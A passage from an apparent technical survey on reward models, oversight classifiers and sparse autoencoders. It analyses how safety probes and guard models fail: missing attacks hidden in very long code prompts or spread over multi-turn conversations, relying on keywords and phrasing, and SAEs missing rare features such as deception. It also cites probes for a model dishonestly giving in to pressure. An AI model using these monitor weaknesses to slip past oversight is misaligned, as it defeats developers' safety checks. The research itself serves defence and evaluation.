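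NormBT improved Reasoning in all four settings, by 5.3 points on average. When models trained with the two losses ranked a pair differently, NormBT's advantage was largest on close pairs. Both results fit the explanation that obvious differences outweigh fine ones in training. The largest Reasoning gain came with lower scores in Chat and Safety, as one would expect from a method that gives distant pairs less weight.

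Reasoning scores vary a lot from run to run. When Xie and colleagues repeated the Gemma comparison with five random seeds on half the data, the gain was 5.2 ± 2.1 points. The improvement is probably real, but a difference of two or three points between single runs is weak evidence of one.

The gains on harder benchmarks were mostly smaller. On RM-Bench, which tests fine distinctions, overall accuracy rose from 57.9% to 59.0%. Accuracy on the hard pairs rose from 29.5% to 32.5%, while accuracy on the easy ones fell slightly. On RewardBench-2, the average rose from 30.1% to 34.2%, and the largest gain was in following precise instructions.

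In a best-of-N test, each reward model picked the best of up to 402 responses for each of 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model graded the picks. NormBT's picks got higher grades than every baseline's. But the grader was also trained on Unified-Feedback, so it may make some of the same mistakes as the smaller models.

### Doubts about the explanation

Chat-Hard consists of deliberately difficult chat comparisons, but switching the loss never changed its score by more than 0.6 points. With Unified-Feedback, both Gemma models scored about 40% there, so they preferred the wrong response more often than not. Weak updates alone would leave a model guessing at around 50%. Switching to the Skywork data raised Gemma's score by 33 points. The problem was therefore probably what Unified-Feedback rewarded, and reweighting the same pairs by distance was unlikely to fix it.

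Removing the running mean $\mu$, so that the weight is one over the distance, made the model worse than one trained with the ordinary loss. Reasoning fell to 65.0% and Chat-Hard to 35.3%. A mundane explanation is that distances drift during training, and without $\mu$ the drift changes the size of the whole loss, which acts like an unplanned change of learning rate. The ablation is therefore better evidence that the method is delicate than that equalising the pairs is a mistake.

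Some of NormBT's benefit may come from steadier training rather than from rebalancing pairs. Gradient clipping caps unusually large updates for a whole batch without rebalancing the pairs inside it. In a single run with Gemma and Unified-Feedback, it raised Reasoning to 78.0%, an increase about half as large as NormBT's.

It is also unclear how much of the problem remains in larger models or with other optimisers. The models had only 2 to 3 billion parameters, and a larger model may place a correct program and its broken copy farther apart. Xie and colleagues used gradient descent with momentum. Adam rescales each parameter's updates, which could change the balance between close and distant pairs, though it doesn't equalise individual pairs as NormBT does.

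Close pairs may also have the least reliable labels. Two responses can be close because they differ by one fatal error, or because they are near-duplicates and the annotator chose almost at random. At a margin of zero, each label pushes the margin with a force of 0.5. If 40% of the labels are wrong, the net push towards the right answer is $0.6 \times 0.5 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.1$, a fifth of what clean labels would give. Multiplying the weight by five restores the net push but also makes the noise five times larger. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They dropped pairs with identical ratings and used fairly well-curated data, so their results don't show how NormBT would perform on raw, noisy preferences.

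### Length as the easy difference

Length is among the most obvious differences between two responses, and early open reward models relied on it far more than its value as a predictor justified. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on three kinds of preferences: human judgments of long answers (WebGPT), upvotes on Stack Exchange, and synthetic preferences about dialogue (RLCD). Always choosing the longer response matched the label on only 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of pairs, respectively. But among eight responses to the same prompt, the correlation between the models' scores and length averaged 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67.

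Singhal and colleagues tracked the margin of every training pair over several epochs. Most pairs stayed near zero and hardly changed, so the models never really learned them. Among the rest, the larger a pair's margin, the more often the preferred response was the longer one. In nearly all the pairs that the models confidently got wrong, people had preferred the shorter response.

They suspect that a small set of easy, length-biased pairs had a disproportionate effect on training. As with easy tokens in fine-tuning, one objection is that late in training the unlearned pairs have larger prediction errors than the easy ones (0.5 at a margin of zero, against 0.05 at a margin of 3). The easy pairs could still have dominated together, since a single preference for length raises all their margins at once. The unlearned pairs may also have labels that no consistent rule can fit. Greater distance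 between short and long responses could add to the effect, but the experiment didn't measure distance.

Singhal and colleagues also retrained the models on roughly half of each dataset, keeping the low-confidence pairs. Accuracy fell from 61.5% to 58.8% on WebGPT, from 70% to 59.5% on Stack Exchange and from 80% to 77.2% on RLCD. It should have risen if the easy pairs had been keeping the models from learning a lot from the neglected ones, so the drop is evidence against that idea. The evidence is weaker because the smaller training set explains some of the drop and the test pairs also reward a preference for length.

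### How much length explains now

A small reward model trained directly on human preferences still shows much the same pattern. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model 25 times, leaving each pair out of five runs to compare how well the model predicted it with and without having trained on it. Length and complexity influenced predictions more for unseen pairs than for pairs the model had trained on. In one of the two datasets, the model preferred longer responses by default and memorised the exceptions. The pairs it got right only after training on them tended to be ones where people had chosen a brief response, sometimes a single word.

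Verhoeven and colleagues also found that the model best fitted the training pairs that people had rated furthest apart, but this did little to help it with similar pairs it had not seen. They consider this a waste of memory that would be better used for difficult comparisons. For one dataset, the training loss included the rating gap, which partly accounts for the result. But the result also held for the other dataset, where the loss did not include the gap. These findings are associations, and five held-out runs per pair give only rough estimates.

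The length bias has reversed in some stronger public reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. They compared an incorrect answer of about 184 words with a correct one of about 171 words, then with the same correct answer padded to about 477. An unbiased model would choose the correct answer equally often either way. An older model performed at chance when the correct answer was short but usually chose it once it was padded. Several newer models chose the correct answer less often when it was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues argue that such efforts can overcorrect. The section on residual targets covers methods for removing length bias and the biases that can replace it.

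Length doesn't always dominate reward scores, though. In *PiKa* (2025), Yin, Liang and colleagues used a reward model to choose among five responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Length correlated with score at 0.31, which accounts for about 10% of the variance. The chosen responses were 7.5% longer than the rejected ones, and the longest response was chosen on 30.8% of prompts, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The responses to each prompt came from the same language model, so they may have varied too little in length for a strong bias to show.

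Some preference for length is also correct, because people share it. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 responses that 1,396 people had rated on a 100-point scale. Of twelve text features, length had the strongest association with the ratings. A response one standard deviation longer than the others in its conversation scored 5.6 points higher, with the other features held fixed. But adding all twelve features to a baseline that already accounted for which language model wrote each response raised the variance explained within conversations only from 0.195 to 0.256. Length is therefore only a small part of what people reward, and a reward model that relies on it as heavily as those from 2023 did greatly exaggerates its importance.

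### Small margins and flat objectives

A reward model can also rank fine distinctions correctly and still be of little use for training. Developers typically use its scores in reinforcement learning, which adjusts the parameters of a language model, called the policy, to raise the average score of its responses. Benchmarks such as RewardBench measure only which response scores higher, but reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the difference.

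Suppose a policy gives one answer with probability $x$ and another with probability $1 - x$, where $x = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and $\theta$ is its only parameter. The average score changes with $\theta$ at the rate

$$x(1-x)(r_1 - r_2).$$

At $x = 0.5$, scores of 1 and $-1$ give a slope of 0.5, while scores of 0.01 and $-0.01$ give 0.005. Both pairs of scores produce a perfect ranking, but the second pair makes the objective a hundred times flatter.

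Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores over the responses that the policy would produce to a prompt. The training time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power $-1/3$. A thousandfold drop in variance multiplies this minimum time by ten, however accurate the reward model is. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps, which real training doesn't have.

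Experiments by Razin and colleagues support this. They used an existing reward model as the ground truth and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with several imperfect copies of it, as well as a perfectly accurate copy built so that its scores were close together. The imperfect copies ranked only 59 to 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly, yet they raised the true reward faster than the perfect one. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and $-0.28$ with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The comparison covers only a handful of reward models, including one built to demonstrate the effect, so the signs of these correlations matter more than their sizes.

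This is most likely to cause trouble with fine distinctions. A policy's answers to a single programming question may be nearly identical, and the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss produces its weakest updates on such pairs. The reward model's training data also matters. In the same experiments, reward models trained only on other models' responses had a variance of 0.31 on the policy's responses, compared with 0.63 for those trained only on the policy's own.

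Multiplying all the scores by a constant raises the variance but is not an easy fix. Training estimates the gradient from a sample of responses, and when the true gradient is tiny, multiplying the scores enlarges the sampling noise along with the gradient. In preliminary experiments by Razin and colleagues, rescaling did not change the results. Best-of-N selection doesn't have this problem because it uses only the ranking, so NormBT's success there doesn't show whether it would make reinforcement learning work better.

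High variance does not guarantee a good reward model either. Of the four public reward models that Razin and colleagues tested, the least accurate had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest rise in the reward model's own scores, but no matching rise in the true reward.

A steep objective of this kind can produce reward models that are biased towards length, like those of 2023. In the WebGPT experiment by Singhal and colleagues, reinforcement learning raised the average score by 0.82 and the average length from 100 to 230 tokens, but the score rose by only 0.02 among responses of similar length. Training with a reward based on length alone worked nearly as well. Simulated annotators preferred the resulting responses to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the learned reward, although those annotators may also have favoured longer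 responses.

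## Oversight classifiers: clear cases and keywords crowd out the borderline

Most oversight classifiers for language models are either guard models or activation probes. A guard model is a separate language model, often a small one, that developers fine-tune to read a prompt or response and output a label such as "safe" or "unsafe". A probe reuses the vectors that the monitored model computes anyway. The simplest kind takes the vector $x_j$ at each of a prompt's $n$ tokens and computes the score

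$$s = b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j,$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The estimated probability of harm is $1/(1+e^{-s})$, and the system flags the prompt when that probability passes a threshold. Probes cost very little to run. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Google DeepMind's best ones cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a Gemini model to classify the prompt.

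Both kinds usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, which easy cases can dominate in two ways. Harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones, so a classifier that rarely flags anything does well on average. Keywords and topics can also separate most harmful training examples from most harmless ones, so learning to track the user's intent would reduce the loss only a little further.

### What a high AUROC can hide

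In an example of a platform that screens its customers, *Inference-Layer Security* (Lee, 2026) assumes that one transaction in 10,000 is malicious, the low end of a range that runs up to 5%. At that rate, a million transactions include 100 malicious ones, and a classifier that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate.

AUROC avoids this flaw because it compares random harmful requests with random harmless ones, regardless of how common each class is. But it counts every harmless request equally, and most of them look nothing like an attack. Two very different classifiers can therefore both have an AUROC of 0.99. The "bell-curve classifier" has normally distributed scores within each class, with equal widths and means 3.29 standard deviations apart. The "topic classifier" separates harmful requests perfectly from everyday ones, but does no better than chance at separating them from the 2% of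 harmless requests on the same topics. Its AUROC is $0.98 \times 1 + 0.02 \times 0.5 = 0.99$.

| False-positive rate | False alarms per million requests | Caught by bell-curve classifier, of 100 | Caught by topic classifier, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 83 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 58 | 5 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 33 | 0.5 |

Even a false-positive rate of 1% produces about 10,000 false alarms for at most 100 real cases. If reviewers can handle only 1,000 flagged requests, the topic classifier finds 5 of the harmful ones, and only by chance. Developers can expose the problem by reporting recall, the share of harmful requests caught, at a very low false-positive rate, and by testing borderline requests separately.

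The imbalance affects training less than these figures suggest, because rare cases can still supply most of the cross-entropy, as in the century of daily predictions, and developers can choose the mix they train on. The Gemini probes were trained on 3,175 prompts. The paper lists 1,969 of them under attacks but doesn't separately count harmless prompts that resemble attacks.

Some of the apparent failure on rare classes comes from how a system turns probabilities into decisions. Lee trained a detector to name the type of attack in simulated user sessions, 98% of which were benign. Picking the most likely class for each session gave a macro-F1 of 0.295. (F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes equally.) Using decision thresholds with the same trained model raised macro-F1 to 0.489 with no loss of accuracy. The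 training had already given rare classes extra weight, so better thresholds might not have been enough without that weighting.

Labels can mislead as well. When the task was only to tell malicious sessions from benign ones, Lee's detector had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.993 against the true labels, but 0.313 against the late and noisy labels that a real safety team would have.

### A handful of positives and thousands of negatives

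If the majority class hid the signal simply because it had more examples, discarding most of the negatives should help. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested this in their spam experiment and in a second task, detecting answers in which a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gives in to pressure and contradicts its own belief. The table shows how much recall, in percentage points at a 1% false-positive rate, the five best probes gained from training on all the negatives (1,750 ordinary emails or 340 honest answers) instead of equal numbers of each class.

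| Test data | AUROC, 1–10 positives | Recall, 1–10 positives | AUROC, 50–150 positives | Recall, 50–150 positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | +0.045 | +9.3 | 0.000 | +1.5 |
| Dishonest answers | +0.055 | +3.4 | +0.007 | +4.1 |
| Spam text messages | +0.012 | −3.1 | −0.011 | −5.9 |

Keeping the negatives helped when positives were very scarce. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain in AUROC almost disappeared, though recall on dishonest answers still improved. The last row shows transfer, with probes trained only on emails and tested on text messages. The extra negatives lowered recall there in both ranges, perhaps because they taught the probes more about ordinary email than about spam.

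These results count against the simple claim that a majority class swamps the signal, but they don't fully test it, because the linear probes and the probes built on sparse autoencoder features used a loss that gave both classes equal total weight. With ten spam emails and 1,750 ordinary ones, each spam email counted 175 times as much as an ordinary one. The extra ordinary emails therefore didn't reduce the spam's share of the loss. They only gave the probe more information about ordinary email, which it would lose if the sample were balanced by discarding them.

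The claim may still hold for unweighted losses. Attention probes learn which tokens to focus on, and the paper lists no class weights for them. They had lower AUROCs with all the negatives but often reached high recall on balanced data. Tyagi and Heimersheim suggest that many negatives can overwhelm these probes. Class weights are the obvious precaution, and focal loss is an alternative.

Increasing the rare class's share of the data soon stops helping if the added examples contain little that is new. Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write extra spam from the few real examples. A modest number of synthetic emails helped about as much as doubling the real ones, but raising the total to ten or twenty times the real number made the probes worse, probably because they began to fit the language model's style.

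### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

The Gemini probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These are hard to identify because defenders ask about the same things as attackers, and both ask questions that resemble ordinary programming questions. The training data included everyday prompts, attack requests and hard negatives, which are harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones. One hard negative is a question about how the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax exploited a known software flaw. Security experts selected and labelled the short attack requests and hard negatives, while the short everyday prompts came from user traffic and Gemini's post-training datasets. The team also generated multi-turn conversations that start innocently and either turn malicious or stay harmless.

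The team trained the probes on plain cross-entropy and weighted the different kinds of error only afterwards, when choosing a threshold and which of 100 training runs to keep. For those choices, it minimised a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives. Because attacks are rare, each missed attack still counts for much more than a false alarm on ordinary traffic, despite the lower weight. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, one missed attack would count as much as 1,000 such false alarms.

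An earlier version gave misses a weight of only 1. The table compares the two versions for the probe the team selected for further study. It also includes Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classified the same prompts from written instructions.

| Error rate | Probe, miss weight 5 | Probe, miss weight 1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, short hard negatives | 6.7% | 2.0% | 14.1% |
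| False alarms, multi-turn hard negatives | 11.5% | 1.6% | 19.7% |
| Missed short attacks | 8.6% | 16.7% | 8.6% |
| Missed multi-turn attacks | 26.3% | 39.4% | 13.5% |

With the lower weight, the probe missed nearly twice as many short attacks, yet its overall error score was 0.88%, compared with 2.64% for the other version. The two scores aren't comparable because they use different weights. Relying on such a score is risky because ordinary traffic supplies most of it, so it can look excellent even when the probe misses attacks. The team changed the weights after seeing how many attacks the probes missed.

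Even the better version raised false alarms about ten times as often on short hard negatives as on ordinary prompts. It also missed a quarter of the multi-turn attacks, of which the training data contained only 41. Rarity in training is a plausible cause, but not the only one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wasn't trained on this data, missed fewer of those attacks but raised even more false alarms on hard negatives, so some of the difficulty comes from the task or its labels rather than the probe's loss. The samples are also small. The percentages for multi-turn hard negatives are consistent with a test set of 61 conversations, in which case 11.5% would be seven conversations.

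The worst failure came from an imbalance within single prompts. The team hid short attack requests in long collections of code, and the resulting prompts often ran to hundreds of thousands of tokens. A linear probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 99% of these attacks, because a 100-token request is only one nine-thousandth of a 900,000-token prompt. The selected probe scores windows of ten tokens and uses the highest score, which cut the misses to 3%. Taking a maximum can also flag harmless prompts, because a long prompt offers many chances for a high score. One probe of this type flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts.

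Passing the selected probe's uncertain cases, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash also gave a lower error than either classifier alone, though the error bars are wide. The more computationally intensive model then runs only on borderline cases.

### Keywords and phrasing

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven language models to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets. On two other collections of harmful prompts, the same kind of probe detected between 0% and 43%.

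To test what the probes had learned, the researchers kept the wording of harmful prompts but removed the harm, for example by changing a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63 to 92% of the rewritten prompts. When the researchers also paraphrased these harmless prompts, the probes correctly passed 83 to 100% of them. The style of a request was therefore enough to trigger the probes, even without a word like "bomb". Alarming words also caused false alarms, and the probes flagged 40 to 80% of harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process.

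This is unsurprising, because the harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections, each with its own typical phrasing. The phrasing therefore predicted the label, just as the red arrows predicted the best chess moves. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases reached over 95% accuracy on most of the same dataset combinations. Using equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts would not have removed this cue.

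That comparison shows that surface cues are enough for these datasets, but the probes may also have used other information. The collapse on new collections also depends on a fixed threshold. If every score in a new collection is lower, a probe can miss nearly all the harmful prompts while still ranking them above harmless ones. The rewriting experiment is stronger evidence because it changes the meaning and keeps the style.

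### Pairs that differ only in intent

Developers can reduce a classifier's reliance on keywords by adding paired counterfactuals to its training data. For each harmful prompt, they write a harmless one with the same topic and vocabulary but a legitimate purpose, so the shared keywords don't help the classifier tell the two apart.

The effect on the gradient is easy to compute for a linear classifier. Let the keyword feature be 3 in both twins, and let the intent feature be 0.3 in the harmful twin and −0.3 in the harmless one. Each example pushes a weight by $(y - p)$ times the feature, where $y$ is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless and $p$ is the predicted probability of harm. Suppose the keyword has already raised $p$ to 0.9 for both. The pushes are

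$$\text{keyword: } 0.1 \times 3 - 0.9 \times 3 = -2.4, \qquad \text{intent: } 0.1 \times 0.3 + 0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.3.$$

The pair lowers the keyword's weight and raises the weight on intent. Without its twin, the harmful prompt would push the intent weight by only 0.03. As long as the classifier predicts the same probability for both twins, the push on the intent weight stays at 0.3 whatever that probability is, so the keyword can't reduce it.

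Training on pairs removes the shortcut but, as with reward models, doesn't enlarge the distinction that remains. When $p = 0.5$ for both twins, their combined gradient on the weights is half the difference between their internal vectors, which is small if the model represents them almost identically.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from Astroware AI, describes two guard models built around such pairs. The developers wrote a safety policy with 2,940 subcategories and gave every harmful one a harmless counterpart. For advice on fire accelerants, for example, a natural counterpart is the forensic analysis of a suspicious fire, which uses the same terms. A language model wrote each harmful prompt together with a harmless one that took a legitimate angle, such as law, history, journalism or detection. Both prompts in a pair always went into the same data split, so that a model could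 not do well on a test prompt by recognising the topic from its counterpart in the training data.

The finished dataset has 1.26 million prompts, of which 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a policy boundary, and 17% are everyday requests. If every prompt in the first two groups contained alarming words, only 42% of the prompts with such words would be harmful. Prompts without them would still be safe, so the words would remain useful for recognizing everyday requests.

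The 0.8-billion-parameter model averaged an F1 of 90.9% on seven English benchmarks, and the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 92.1%. The best competing open guard model, with 7 billion parameters, averaged 87.0%. The smaller model had a false-positive rate of 4.3% and missed 9.5% of harmful prompts. The report gives two inconsistent sets of error rates for the larger model.

The report doesn't compare HaloGuard with a model trained without the pairs, so it is unclear how much they contributed. The developers also used training prompts from several of the benchmark sources as style examples, including the sources of the two benchmarks where HaloGuard's lead was largest. On PolyGuardPrompts, a multilingual benchmark, most of the lead disappeared. The HaloGuard models scored 86.1% and 88.0%, compared with 87.1% for the same 7-billion-parameter competitor. That benchmark may favour the competitor,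 because the same team made both.

The developers reviewed 1,420 of their models' errors and attributed 77% of the missed harms, but only 3% of the false alarms, to incorrect benchmark labels. They were judging their own models by their own policy, but even their review shows that false alarms on harmless prompts, the main target of the pairs, are a real weakness.

*HaloGuard 1.0* also shows that changing only one side of a pair can create a new shortcut. In an early version, the developers translated only the harmful prompts. The model then flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty, because it had learned to associate non-Latin scripts with harm. Translating both prompts in each pair reduced the problem, but the smaller model still flagged 69% of harmless prompts in Indic languages and 63% in Southeast Asian ones.

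### Do the pairs generalise?

Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on images in *SafetyPairs*. They took unsafe photographs from the LlavaGuard dataset and used an image editor to remove only what made each one unsafe, such as a weapon or an insulting gesture. Automatic checks rejected 72% of the edits and people rejected 23% of the rest, leaving 1,510 pairs.

In the low-sample experiment, they trained linear probes on the outputs of four image encoders, with 2 to 32 examples per class. Adding the edited safe versions of the unsafe training images improved both F1 and AUROC on held-out, unedited LlavaGuard images, so the probes had learned something that carried over from edited images to real ones. But the edits also enlarged the safe class, and Tyagi and Heimersheim's results suggest that extra negatives alone can help when data is scarce.

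Helbling and colleagues also found that the image encoder of one vision-language model gave the two images in a pair unusually similar vectors. The more similar the vectors, the more often the model misclassified the pair. Across eight models, the most common error on a pair was to call both images safe. These results fit the worry that the distinction left between paired images is hard to learn from a model's existing representations.

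Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to judge single responses on six yes-or-no criteria, including criminality and the leaking of unsafe content. For each training response, another language model wrote a counterpart with the opposite label, and a third model had to confirm both labels with the pair shown in each order. The judge then learned both to label single responses and to choose between the two in a pair.

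Adding the pairs raised average macro-F1 from 87.9% to 90.4%, with gains on all six criteria. The gains were smaller on the two safety criteria, criminality (89.4% to 91.3%) and leakage (88.6% to 89.6%). Training on the pairs alone gave only 75.9%, barely above the untrained judge's 74.5%, so the pairs were useful mainly as a supplement to ordinary examples.

The pairs were added to the ordinary data, so some of the gain may come from the larger training set. The test responses were new but came from the same sources as the training data. The experiment therefore supports the claim that pairs sharpen a classifier's boundary within familiar data, but it is weaker evidence that a classifier trained on them would avoid the collapse that Wang and colleagues saw on unfamiliar collections.

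## Sparse autoencoders: frequent features are reconstructed first

Training an oversight classifier requires labelled examples of what developers want to catch. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, so it might find a feature that nobody thought to look for, which is much of its appeal for safety work. But without labels, what it learns depends almost entirely on which features reduce the reconstruction error.

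SAEs rest on the hypothesis that a language model represents concepts as directions in its activation space, and that it packs in more of them than the space has dimensions. An activation vector $x$ is then a sum of a few feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly the feature is present. The SAE's encoder turns $x$ into a long list of numbers $z$, most of them zero, and its decoder adds up the corresponding dictionary directions to produce a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Researchers call each entry in the dictionary a latent, which helps to separate what the SAE has learned from the features that are really in the model. The traditional loss is

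$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the price of using latents. Newer designs limit the number of active latents in other ways. TopK keeps the $k$ largest on each input, while BatchTopK keeps the largest across a whole batch, so some inputs get more than others. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold. Matryoshka SAEs nest small dictionaries inside larger ones and train each to reconstruct the input by itself.

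### What a missing feature costs

Suppose feature $i$ is active on a fraction $p_i$ of inputs and has size $m_i$ when it is active, and suppose for now that all feature directions are at right angles. If the dictionary has no latent for the feature, the reconstruction is off by a vector of length $m_i$ whenever the feature occurs. Squared errors in perpendicular directions add up, so the average squared error is

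$$\sum_{i\ \text{missing}} p_i\, m_i^2.$$

As in Huang and colleagues' linear model, an SAE with $N$ latents does best when they represent the $N$ features with the largest $p\,m^2$. An invented example has four features and a dictionary with room for two.

| Feature | $p$ | $m$ | $p\,m^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text is computer code | 0.1 | 2 | 0.4 |
| The sentence is a question | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
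| The speaker intends to deceive | 0.0001 | 10 | 0.01 |
| The speaker is slightly unsure | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.009 |

The best dictionary keeps code and questions and removes about 96% of the squared error. It drops deception because deception is rare, and uncertainty because uncertainty is small. Missing deception adds 100 to the squared error on an input, a hundred times what missing a question adds, but deception occurs too rarely for this to matter in the average. Deception would have to be five times as frequent, or about 2.2 times as large, to contribute as much to the average error as questions do.

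The sparsity penalty further reduces the benefit of learning small features. With the loss above, the best activation for a feature of size $m > \lambda/2$ is $m - \lambda/2$, and a latent for it lowers the average loss by $p\,(m - \lambda/2)^2$. For a feature smaller than $\lambda/2$, a latent doesn't lower the loss at all, even in an unlimited dictionary.

Very large features cause a different problem. In some language models, a single direction accounts for at least 93% of the variance in the activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies such models, which the section on residual targets discusses further.

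A bigger dictionary helps with rare features, but slowly. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) analyse the case where all features have size 1 and the $i$-th most frequent one has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. Each added latent then goes to the next most frequent feature, and with $N$ latents, the error that more latents could remove is proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$. If $\alpha = 0.5$, halving that error takes four times as many latents. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) cite an example from Anthropic's work on a large SAE, which had latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods but none for smaller places such as coffee shops. Capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens might take a billion latents.

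### Known features, and a result that frequency can't explain

Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations, under more favorable conditions than SAEs have in practice. Each activation had 100 dimensions and contained about 20 of 3,200 possible features. The SAEs had 3,200 latents, one for every feature, and the correct target for the number active at once. In the heavy-tailed version, feature frequencies ranged from about one input in 16 to one in 300,000.

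All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered 7 to 9%. The most frequent 8% of features supply a little over half the variance. The rarest 57% supply less than 2%, so an SAE could miss all of them with little change in the variance it explains.

The dictionary had a latent for each rare feature, so lack of space can't explain why they went missing. Slow learning of rare features probably contributed, but a second version of the experiment points to another cause. In this version, every feature was active on one input in 160, so none had an advantage from frequency. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a close match in the dictionary (cosine similarity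 above 0.8).

The three designs did better when the features had unequal frequencies, presumably because some were then common enough to stand out. So frequency affects which features an SAE finds, but something else can stop it from finding any.

One candidate is overlap. With 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, many different combinations of latents can produce nearly the same vector. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. Three features have sizes 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the model stores them in two dimensions, with the second and third pointing in opposite directions. These two mostly cancel, leaving the vector $(0.5, 0.2)$. An SAE with exactly the right three directions in its dictionary assigns them 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The strongest feature then looks weaker than the first, and the third has disappeared, but the reconstruction is perfect,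 so training has no error left to reduce.

Cui and colleagues prove that an SAE recovers every feature when features are so sparse that two or more are almost never active at once. They conclude that full recovery generally fails when features are less sparse.

Overlap may also explain why TopK was the exception. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, use the example of a wet lawn, which could mean rain or a sprinkler. If the roof is wet too, it probably rained, so the sprinkler becomes less likely. They prove that when directions overlap, an encoder that computes each latent from one weighted sum of the input generally can't lower one explanation in light of another exactly. JumpReLU works this way, and so do BatchTopK and Matryoshka once their thresholds are fixed. TopK doesn't, because whether a latent stays active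 depends on the values of the other latents for that input. The encoders split the same way in the equal-frequency experiment, but the proof doesn't give the size of the errors, so the match is suggestive at best.

Another known fault is absorption, in which a latent for a general feature fails to fire on some inputs because a more specific latent fires instead. Absorption doesn't seem to be worse for rare features. *C²R* (2026) looked at 26 latents for letters of the alphabet and found that absorption was, if anything, slightly more common for frequent letters. However, the SAE was trained with a method meant to reduce absorption, and 26 letters are a small sample.

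### Near-random dictionaries on real activations

Nobody has a list of the true features in a real language model, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect tests. Korznikov and colleagues examined whether those tests would detect a wrong dictionary. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B in the usual way, then trained others whose dictionary directions had to stay close to random starting points. The table gives results for BatchTopK. Concept detection measures how well the best single latent identifies something like a person's profession. Causal editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a thing, such as which country Paris is in, without changing its other facts.

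| | Trained normally | Cosine with random start at least 0.8 | At least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Concept detection | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

Interpretability scores were also close, at 0.90 for the normal SAE and 0.88 for the one with the looser constraint. To get these scores, one language model describes what activates a latent, and another uses the description to predict whether the latent will fire on new text.

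Dictionaries trained under the looser constraint could still have learned quite a lot, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can have a cosine of 0.6 with a true feature. The 0.95 limit allows a cosine of only about 0.3, but dictionaries trained under it still score nearly as well on the two practical tests.

Korznikov and colleagues say that their baselines "match" trained SAEs, which is a bit too strong. Across two language models and several designs, normal SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better at concept detection in 21 and at editing in 20. The results are better evidence that scores on these tests depend little on finding the right features than that SAEs don't find them. The same applies to TopK, whose constrained versions were also competitive on real activations. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that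 TopK's success on artificial data came from the simplified set-up. That may be right, but these tests can't settle it, because their scores hardly differ between good and poor dictionaries.

The course of training is more directly relevant to rare features. After 5% of a JumpReLU run, the SAE explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, but most of its directions had hardly moved from their random starts. Most of the improvement in the loss therefore came before the dictionary had learned much.

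Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs rather than a verdict on the method. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already announced in March 2025 that it was giving SAE research lower priority after disappointing results on practical tasks.

### Tiling a curved feature

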